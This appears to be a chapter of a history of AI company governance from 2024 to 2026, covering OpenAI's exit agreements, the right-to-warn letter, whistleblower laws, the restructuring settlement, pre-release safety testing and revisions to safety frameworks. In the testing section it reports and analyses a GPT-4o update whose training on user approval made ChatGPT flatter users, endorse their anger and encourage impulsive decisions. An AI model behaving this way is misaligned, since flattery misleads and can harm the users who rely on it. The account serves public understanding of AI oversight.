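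With a published schedule, the researchers would have known within months whether OpenAI was behind on its pledge. They could have carried unused computing hours forward instead of wasting chips on experiments that were not ready.

The budget also needed a named owner. Leike led the research but depended on McGrew, Murati and other executives for chips, and they had other teams and products to supply. This let management refuse his requests one at a time, whereas it would have had to take compute away from him openly if he had controlled the budget himself.

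Finally, an outside auditor could have published the hours of computing used each year, with the type of chip and the purpose. The senators could then have compared OpenAI's use with its promise. As things stand, OpenAI can choose which safety work to count, and under the reading of the pledge that allows the most delay, it has until July 2027 to deliver.

OpenAI could still have withdrawn a pledge with all these features, as Google dropped its limits on weapons and surveillance work in 2025, but it would have had to do so publicly. The pledge would have been binding only if OpenAI had owed the compute to someone who could sue for it, such as an independent research institute with a contract for a fixed number of chip-hours.

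## The right-to-warn letter and the fight over OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 to 2025

Some of the researchers who left OpenAI in spring 2024 kept trying to influence it from outside. They appealed to people who could compel the company to act: lawmakers, regulators, a judge, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. They campaigned to protect employees who speak up about dangerous AI, and to stop OpenAI from freeing its business from its nonprofit's control. Before either campaign could get far, former staff had to get out of contracts under which criticizing the company could cost them a lot of money.

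### How OpenAI tied equity to silence

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or is earned, when an employee has worked there for a set time. Employees tend to regard vested equity as pay they have already earned. Because OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock market, employees could usually sell them only when the company arranged a sale.

From 2019, OpenAI's exit documents let the company cancel a departing employee's vested equity if she did not sign a general release within 60 days. The release came with the non-disparagement agreement. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who disclosed the terms on 17 May 2024, wrote that they forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI "for the rest of their lives", according to Futurism. OpenAI offered employees nothing for signing beyond what they had already earned.

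Documents obtained by Vox show that OpenAI gave at least two people seven days to sign, and that its representative resisted when one of them asked for another week. They also show that when a former employee refused to sign and found a lawyer, the company changed its threat and told him it could bar him from future share sales, which would have left him with equity he could not sell.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. He wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality terms he had signed on joining still applied. In an online discussion that simeon_c started about compensating him, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity he was giving up made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed that this meant the family had $15 left for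 every $85 he gave up.

Altman apologised the day after the first Vox article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Gizmodo reported that further leaked documents suggested he did know, because he and other executives had signed papers that made equity depend on silence. He had signed company documents in April 2023 that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel equity. This does not prove that he lied, since chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely, but it is harder to believe that nobody in senior management understood terms the company had been pressing on departing staff for years.

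OpenAI gave way on 23 May. In a memo reported by NBC Los Angeles, the company promised former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which it had also promised not to criticise the employee. This is presumably why Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) referred to "a majority" of past employees.

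Altman and Jason Kwon maintained that the company had begun fixing the paperwork about a month before the disclosure. If they are right, the work began around the time Kokotajlo refused to sign. Altman at first only invited worried former employees to contact him, and OpenAI announced the general release only after Vox had published documents signed by executives. The people who refused to sign and the people who leaked the documents therefore very probably caused the change, with the help of the press. OpenAI is not known to have reversed it.

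OpenAI gave up little with the concession, because it had never cancelled anyone's equity. The old terms also threatened the savings of every employee, including those who did not worry about AI risk, and their disclosure caused an uproar inside the company. The staff's financial interests now helped Altman's critics, whereas during the crisis of November 2023 they had worked against the directors who were trying to restrain him.

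### What the signatories wanted

On 4 June 2024 Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo and 11 other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

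The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than the public about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervise these companies effectively, they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked the companies to make four commitments:

1. not to use agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits;
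2. to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
3. to let current and former employees raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Companies have stronger grounds for refusing the commitment on confidential information than for refusing the others. An employee who misjudges a risk, or who has lost an argument, could publish details that help attackers or competitors. The signatories agreed that people should disclose no more than necessary, and should first use the anonymous channel once a company had created one. But each employee would still decide alone whether that channel had failed. OpenAI and three safety researchers it dismissed in 2026 disagreed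 about this kind of conduct. According to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026), the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and they said it was punishing them for being outspoken.

American whistleblower law offered little help because it mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. In 2024 no American law forbade releasing a model on the grounds that it gave useful advice on growing a dangerous virus. A researcher who told an official that managers had decided to release such a model would not be reporting a crime, even if the decision was reckless, and the company might be free to dismiss her. If executives had also told investors about a safety test that they never ran, she could report possible fraud and the law would probably protect her, but that protection would not depend on how dangerous the model was.

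The signatories may also have had in mind OpenAI's firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024. thezvi noted in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner's account came out in the same week as the letter. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had fired him over a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers, and that he had earlier annoyed managers by sending directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI disputed parts of his account.

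Critics of the letter could fairly ask for more facts. Platformer warned that readers who wanted shocking allegations would be disappointed, since Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the press was about Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4. It suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why there were so few specific allegations. Microsoft later confirmed the test. One incident is limited evidence, but it supports the signatories' claim that employees know about breaches that companies do not disclose.

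### What followed the letter

No leading AI company is known to have accepted all four commitments. Several related changes came later, but the letter was at most partly responsible for any of them.

OpenAI already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" when the letter appeared in June 2024, and had just formed a Safety and Security Committee, The Decoder noted. That October, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. It tells staff how to report problems inside the company and confirms that they may go to government agencies without permission. It does not create a channel to an independent expert organisation or protect someone who publishes confidential information. By October OpenAI had also faced questions from senators and a complaint to a regulator, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed to the policy. OpenAI is not known to have withdrawn the hotline or the policy, but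 its managers can change either.

The complaint went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and became public in July 2024. Anonymous whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators, and to give up the rewards that the SEC pays for useful tips. The SEC forbids companies, including private ones, from obstructing people who want to report to it. Because the complaint was about contracts, the whistleblowers could have filed it without the open letter. The SEC is not publicly known to have taken any action against OpenAI over the complaint.

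Insiders also supported SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener had introduced in February 2024, four months before the letter. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down, and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another signatory of the right-to-warn letter, publicly criticised their former employer for doing so. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. He vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were.

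Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models, and in June 2025 they recommended whistleblower protections, among other measures. By then Wiener had introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which at first consisted mainly of whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. He added rules on safety reporting later. Wiener probably started with whistleblowers both because the exit agreements and the letter had made their problem well known and because that part of the vetoed bill had caused the least opposition. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

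SB 53 extends whistleblower protection to some conduct that is dangerous but not illegal. A developer of frontier models may not silence or punish a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. This is, roughly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The employee doesn't have to show that the company broke any other law. She can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

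The protection is much narrower than the signatories wanted. It covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may not be protected. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. As late as October 2026, Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

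A federal bill would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. It would forbid employers to punish people who report "AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations". Violations would include failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the conduct is otherwise legal. An employee could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue, and no contract could remove that right.

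Senator Chuck Grassley justified the bill by citing AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The 2024 disclosure of OpenAI's exit terms is therefore a more likely cause of the bill than the letter, though Kokotajlo helped bring about both. Grassley's office later announced that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, had written in support. By June 2026 the bill was still in the Senate committee that received it on the day it was introduced, and only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

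### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

From 2019 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business. In December 2024 the company proposed to end that control and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, the legal form that Anthropic uses. The nonprofit would own some of the business's shares and fund charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had once expected, and that investors wanted ordinary shares without a cap on profits. SoftBank, a Japanese company leading a $40 billion investment, could cut that amount by up to half if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. The plan would also have created one of the world's richest charities, and after November 2023 people could reasonably doubt that the nonprofit's control was worth much. Opponents replied that no amount of charitable spending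 could replace the power to stop a dangerous project, and that OpenAI had attracted its early donors and staff by promising that the nonprofit would keep that power.

Twelve former employees took this argument to court. On 11 April 2025 the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked permission to file a brief for them in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI as a "friend of the court" brief, which lets outsiders give a judge their views. They argued that giving up the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*, 2025). Most had worked on AI safety or policy, and four had signed the right-to-warn letter.

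One of them, Todor Markov, added a personal declaration. According to Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, he had come to believe that OpenAI used its charter as a "smoke screen" to attract and keep idealistic staff while it grew without any real check. He also accused Altman of lying to staff about his part in the exit agreements. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won. OpenAI answered that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", which did not address the former employees' worry that the nonprofit would survive but lose control of the business.

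Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief a few weeks later. She found that it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions she had to decide at that stage. Rosie Campbell, one of the 12, gave evidence at the trial in 2026.

A second appeal went to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had more power over the plan. In an open letter that Goldman (2025) covered on 23 April 2025, more than 30 experts, nine of them former OpenAI employees, urged the two officials to intervene. Page Hedley, the former adviser who had objected to OpenAI's "countries plan" years before, helped lead the campaign.

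The attorneys general mattered because a charity has no owners who can sue its directors for neglecting its purpose. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Either attorney general could have gone to court to block the restructuring, and investors would not have wanted shares in a company whose structure a judge might later undo.

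On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, with no cap on profits. The attorneys general spent nearly six more months negotiating what the nonprofit's control would mean.

### What the opponents won and lost

OpenAI signed an agreement with California on 27 October 2025, and Delaware announced its own conditions the next day. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Hedley and three lawyers and campaigners, compares the outcome with both the original plan and the previous structure. The table gives the main differences.

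| Issue | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full control of management | None beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Approval of safety and security decisions; power to appoint and remove directors |
| Nonprofit decides what to do with AGI | Yes | No | No |
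| Promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI | Yes | Not mentioned | Kept, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | About 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold in 15 years |

The biggest gain for people worried about dangerous releases concerns the Safety and Security Committee. Under the agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model has passed the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own framework. Its members must ignore the interests of shareholders in these decisions. They are directors of the nonprofit, whereas the Safety Advisory Group consists of staff. Altman was a member of the committee until September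 2024, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

The nonprofit's board had already given the committee powers of this kind in September 2024, in a document that OpenAI has not published. The settlement made them harder to take away. The board could previously have abolished the committee in a private vote, but it must now tell the attorneys general in advance about material changes to the committee's authority. The attorneys general did not get an explicit veto over such changes, but the notice would give them time to sue. California's agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

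It is less certain that the committee would stop a profitable release. Its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees, and they depend on those employees to tell them what a model can do. Poor information had severely hampered the 2023 board. To address this, the settlement lets Kolter attend every meeting of the company's board and receive the same information as its directors, but that helps only if managers keep that board properly informed. Not For Private Gain called for the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts. Soon after the settlement, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release.

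The directors also have divided loyalties. When the restructuring took effect, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and the attorneys general required only one more exception within a year. A director may have to disregard shareholders when judging whether a model is safe, then weigh their interests when discussing the budget. California's agreement requires annual training on these duties, which seems a weak remedy.

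The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen considers the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. That attempt complicates Weissman's reason, but its failure within five days supports his conclusion. The power to hold back one model may be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because staff could keep their jobs and shares while they fixed the model.

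The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, but shareholders, including the nonprofit, can remove them by a two-thirds vote. They can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it. This strongly protects a director who annoys investors by delaying a model, although the protection weakens if OpenAI issues new shares that reduce the nonprofit's stake.

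The nonprofit's stake rose from a reported $30 billion in January 2025 to about $130 billion. Much of the increase came from OpenAI's growth. At the earlier 9% to 19%, the nonprofit would have owned $45 billion to $95 billion of a company now worth $500 billion, so better terms account for roughly $35 billion to $85 billion of its current stake. In exchange, it gave up all profits above the old caps, which might have been worth far more if OpenAI built AGI. Its right to extra shares if OpenAI's value grows tenfold quickly enough could also make directors less cautious.

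The opponents' most serious loss was the nonprofit's power to decide not to sell AGI at all, which it had under the old structure. The nonprofit can now intervene only through its approval of safety decisions and its choice of directors. The company may also put profit before the mission in matters that do not count as safety or security, and Not For Private Gain warns that these could include lobbying against regulation.

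### Who changed the plan?

The attorneys general deserve most of the credit. Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the former employees' brief, and hired her own lawyers and an investment bank to examine the plan. Rob Bonta of California told Fortune (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half. Jennings's office says that OpenAI dropped its original proposal after "engagement and prompting" by both attorneys general. Her office has an interest in claiming credit, but OpenAI also named them when it announced the change. They could legally block the deal, and investors were pressing OpenAI to finish it.

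Musk's lawsuit probably helped, though less than its publicity suggested. In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to stop the restructuring before a trial, but she offered to hold an early one, so OpenAI's lawyers had to allow for the chance that she would later undo the restructuring. Musk had also offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February. The board rejected the bid, but it would then have struggled to justify giving up control for $30 billion. Musk's claims failed in 2026, but nobody knew in 2025 that they would, so the case could still add to the pressure. After the loss, his lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune, and the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact.

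Civil society groups kept raising the issue with both attorneys general. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, pressed Bonta from early 2025 to protect the charity's assets, and OpenAI's reference to "civic leaders" suggests that these groups had some effect. They could tell the attorneys general that a strict settlement would have public support. That support may have made it easier for Bonta to insist on conditions, even though OpenAI had good lawyers and promised jobs and investment in California.

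The former employees probably did not cause the reversal in May. OpenAI announced it 12 days after reports of their open letter, which left little time for a decision of that size, and the attorneys general were already negotiating. The former employees may have had more influence on the terms that followed. The 12 who went to court had built their case on OpenAI's charter, and the attorneys general later made the company adopt the charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this one of the key concessions. Her staff could have read the charter themselves, but former employees could explain how OpenAI had used it to recruit them and what managers did when it became inconvenient.

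They could do this openly because of the concession OpenAI had made in May 2024. Under the old exit terms, OpenAI could have cancelled the equity of someone who signed the non-disparagement agreement and then called the charter a smoke screen. When Markov called it that in April 2025, the only risk to his equity was that it would lose value.

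## Safety testing and release decisions, 2024 to mid-2026

The OpenAI directors who can halt a release depend on staff to tell them what a model can do. The employees who test models are often the first to notice a problem, sometimes only days before a scheduled launch. Across seven cases at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2024 and mid-2026, testers had the most influence when a written rule required the company to act on their results, and the least when they could only say that something seemed wrong.

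### Launches that kept to schedule

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Its safety team had a new procedure for testing whether a model could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Three people told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the Sun Journal, that members of the team felt pressured to rush these tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that the tests took one week and quoted one source as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

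According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company's safety framework allowed it to release only models that scored "medium" risk or lower once safeguards were in place. GPT-4o scored medium, so it could be released. No tester is known to have found a danger that executives then ignored. The complaint was that a week was too short to be sure of the score. The framework specified which score would block a launch but did not guarantee testers enough time to determine it. OpenAI published the system card almost three months after the launch, too late for outsiders to question the score beforehand. A White House spokeswoman, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, said only that President Biden expected companies to meet their voluntary commitments.

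By April 2025 short tests seemed to have become normal. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI now gave testers days, where it had once allowed months. One tester called this "reckless" and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*). City AM compared the new schedule with the six months OpenAI had spent on GPT-4. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI used much of that time to train the model to behave better.

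OpenAI had also automated more of its testing. Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that automated tests could keep up with more frequent releases and that experts would still examine models in depth. Automated tests can quickly measure anticipated dangers, but people need time to find unfamiliar ones. The testers' objections are on record only anonymously, and no tester is known to have tried to stop a particular release.

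Later that month, an unfamiliar problem got past OpenAI's checks. An update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April, made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One rewarded the model during reinforcement learning for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People often prefer agreeable answers, and together the changes weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Joanne Jang, who ran OpenAI's work on model behaviour, admitted that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used this feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

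The update did well in automated tests before its launch, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests that could block a launch measured flattery. OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, and some of them reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and did not name flattery. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the favourable results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the flattery was obvious, and the next day OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

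Safety and commerce are hard to separate in this decision because the figures that reassured OpenAI largely measured how much people enjoyed the product. The company promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the user trials looked good. It also added tests for flattery. As of mid-2026, it was not publicly known to have stopped a launch on such grounds.

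### Releases that the companies delayed or limited

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes how the company reached the decision. One team tested the model for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, and a second team looked for weaknesses in that report. Both teams' work went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety framework. The two officials made the decision together.

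The testers found that Opus 4 was much better than its predecessor at tasks related to acquiring dangerous viruses. Several outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Nobody could tell whether it had crossed the threshold for helping people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's rules required stricter safeguards unless the company could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so this uncertainty favoured caution. At OpenAI a month earlier, testers' doubts had to outweigh good results to justify caution.

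Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check questions and answers in real time and block those about making such weapons. It also put in place more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the computers holding the model's weights. The classifiers used extra computing power and would sometimes block legitimate questions, so the company had some commercial reason to do without them. There is no record of staff objecting to the launch plans or of the safeguards delaying the release.

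That summer OpenAI twice postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, which anyone could download and run. On 10 June Altman moved the release from June to later in the summer, saying that researchers had achieved something unexpected that would be worth the wait. On 11 July, days before the new date, he postponed it again, this time for more safety tests, and pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once it had published them. Its researchers then trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might, and found that it stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold. OpenAI released the model on 5 August.

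Safety testing therefore explains at most about three weeks of the delay. A Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a strong open-weight model on the day of the second postponement, so OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve its own. Waiting cost OpenAI fairly little money, since it would not be charging people to download the model. No staff objection is known.

Staff objections are better documented in the case of ChatGPT's "adult mode". Altman announced in October 2025 that the chatbot would offer erotic conversations to adults. After two delays, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority reported that employees feared users would become unhealthily attached to the chatbot and minors would see sexual material.

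The second fear was well founded, because OpenAI's age check mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week, so the check could have let in about 12 million of them. The company's advisory board on well-being had already unanimously opposed the feature, and one member warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach".

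But investors also thought the feature would earn too little to justify the risk. OpenAI had said it delayed adult mode earlier because other work was more important, and in the week it shelved the feature it also closed Sora, its video app. The company was evidently cutting back on side projects. Employees probably helped to end adult mode, but the advisers' unanimous opposition had not stopped it, so safety objections alone might not have been enough.

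In April 2026, Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos model only to selected organisations, many of which build or maintain widely used software. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix them before attackers had anything comparable. OpenAI had also staged the release of GPT-2, but Mythos could already do the harm in question. The restriction may also have suited Anthropic commercially, because Mythos was expensive to run and the publicity was flattering. No staff objection is known. No written threshold applied either, because the version of Anthropic's safety framework then in force had dropped its references to cyberattacks, as Williams and Freund observed in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

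### When a written rule helps

The table compares the seven cases.

| Case | Written rule | Commercial incentive | Staff objections on record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Model scored within the limit | To launch on time | Yes, anonymous | Launched on schedule |
| Shorter tests, April 2025 | No score above the limit known | To release more often | Yes, anonymous | No release known to have changed |
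| Flattering update, April 2025 | None on flattery | To launch | Yes, reported by OpenAI | Launched, then withdrawn |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Uncertainty triggered safeguards | To avoid their cost | None known | Launched with stricter safeguards |
| Open-weight model, summer 2025 | Model stayed below the threshold | Unclear | None known | About three weeks' delay for safety |
| Adult mode, March 2026 | None known | To drop it | Yes | Shelved |
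| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | None on cyberattacks | Mixed | None known | Limited access |

Staff objected on record in four cases. OpenAI changed its plans before launch in only one, when investors wanted the same thing. Opus 4 is the only case in which a written rule clearly led a company to accept a burden it might otherwise have avoided. Anthropic might have built some of the safeguards anyway, but it says its framework made them a requirement for launch, and the timing supports that.

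Seven cases are too few to prove much, and reporters are more likely to hear about a rushed test than about one that quietly delayed a model. Executives also sometimes choose caution when no rule requires it, as they did with the open-weight model and Mythos. A rule matters most when executives would rather go ahead. To help testers, it has to cover the danger they find, give them time to look for it, and specify what happens if the result is unclear. GPT-4o's testers had too little time, and no rule covered the concern of the people who tried the flattering update.

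Naming a decision-maker is of limited use by itself, since somebody at OpenAI always had the authority to postpone a launch. At Anthropic, the two people who made the decision had to answer a specific question about the model, using a written report that another team had already criticised, which made a bad or uncertain result much harder to dismiss.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Testers can rely on such a rule only until managers rewrite it. OpenAI rewrote its own in April 2025, ten days before it finished releasing the flattering update. The new *Preparedness Framework* allowed OpenAI to reduce safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, subject to the conditions described earlier.

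The reasoning is that if attackers can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's own model prevent less harm but still drive customers away. Fortune (2025) quoted critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. The obvious objection is that the least careful company could set the standard for everyone. If each developer may relax its rules because another has done so, all can become less safe without any breaking a promise. OpenAI limits this risk by requiring itself to stay more protective than the rival, but it also judges whether it has met that condition. OpenAI is not publicly known to have used the clause.

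The same revision narrowed what testers could block. OpenAI would set thresholds only for dangers that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. This excluded persuasion, the one area in which GPT-4o had scored above "low" a year before. Fortune reported the complaint that testing for disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary. OpenAI replied that it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior and its restrictions on political campaigning. The harm from a chatbot that gradually makes its users more dependent or deluded would also, in most cases, be neither instantaneous nor irreversible, so the framework could not have caught the flattering update.

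### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic had made the stronger promise in September 2023. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. Competitors' actions could justify an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe.

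Anthropic loosened this promise in stages. In October 2024 it broadened the exception to let it lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have to admit how great the risk was and press the American government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar clause on rivals six months later. Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the permitted interval between rounds from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed work.

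A smaller change in May 2025 attracted more suspicion. Eight days before launching Opus 4, Anthropic amended its security standard so that it no longer had to protect a model's weights against theft by employees with access to the systems that process them. It called the revision minor. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, a collection of short posts, Greenblatt objected that a large share of technical staff might have such access, and that criminals often break into a company through an employee's account. He suspected that Anthropic could not have met the old standard, though he allowed that it might have had temporary protections. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that a company may honestly learn, as a danger gets closer, that a lower standard is enough, but he agreed that even a short public comment period would help. Greenblatt has the stronger argument, because outsiders cannot tell an honest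 correction from a convenient one when the company makes it about a week before the rule applies.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Holden Karnofsky, the former OpenAI director, led the rewrite. Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- If one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.
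- The thresholds had turned out to be vague. Models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they would help a real attacker. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models were available before they ended.
- A single company could not provide some of the safeguards planned for later models. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of protection against state hackers "currently not possible".

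Anthropic also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation had influenced the decision, according to Firstpost.

Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, give another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop work, so the company had a strong incentive not to declare it. The Opus 4 rule worked partly because the safeguards it required were practical to implement. Managers would have much more reason to pressure testers if a test result could halt the whole business.

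Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises delay in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the situation that Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for, in which several companies are at a similar stage and at least one is careless.

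Many critics accepted the reasoning but still held Anthropic responsible for breaking its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to support the company, and that its new promises deserved less trust as a result. He also thought admitting the change openly was better than breaking the policy later. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, but he also called the old version "obviously unworkable".

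Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had once rebuked a sceptic by insisting that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he said he had meant only that it stated where the lines were, not that the company would never move them. His colleague Sam Bowman defended the change and said that Anthropic had misjudged how governments would respond to AI. No current employee is known to have opposed the rewrite publicly. Safety-minded insiders changed a major decision here, using their influence to remove a constraint they had come to think was harmful.

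Williams and Freund initially disliked the new policy but came to accept most of it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest statement to a promise it would not keep. But they pointed out that a pause would have alarmed governments and the public far more than a report admitting to high risk. They also feared that other companies would copy the retreat but not the new disclosures.

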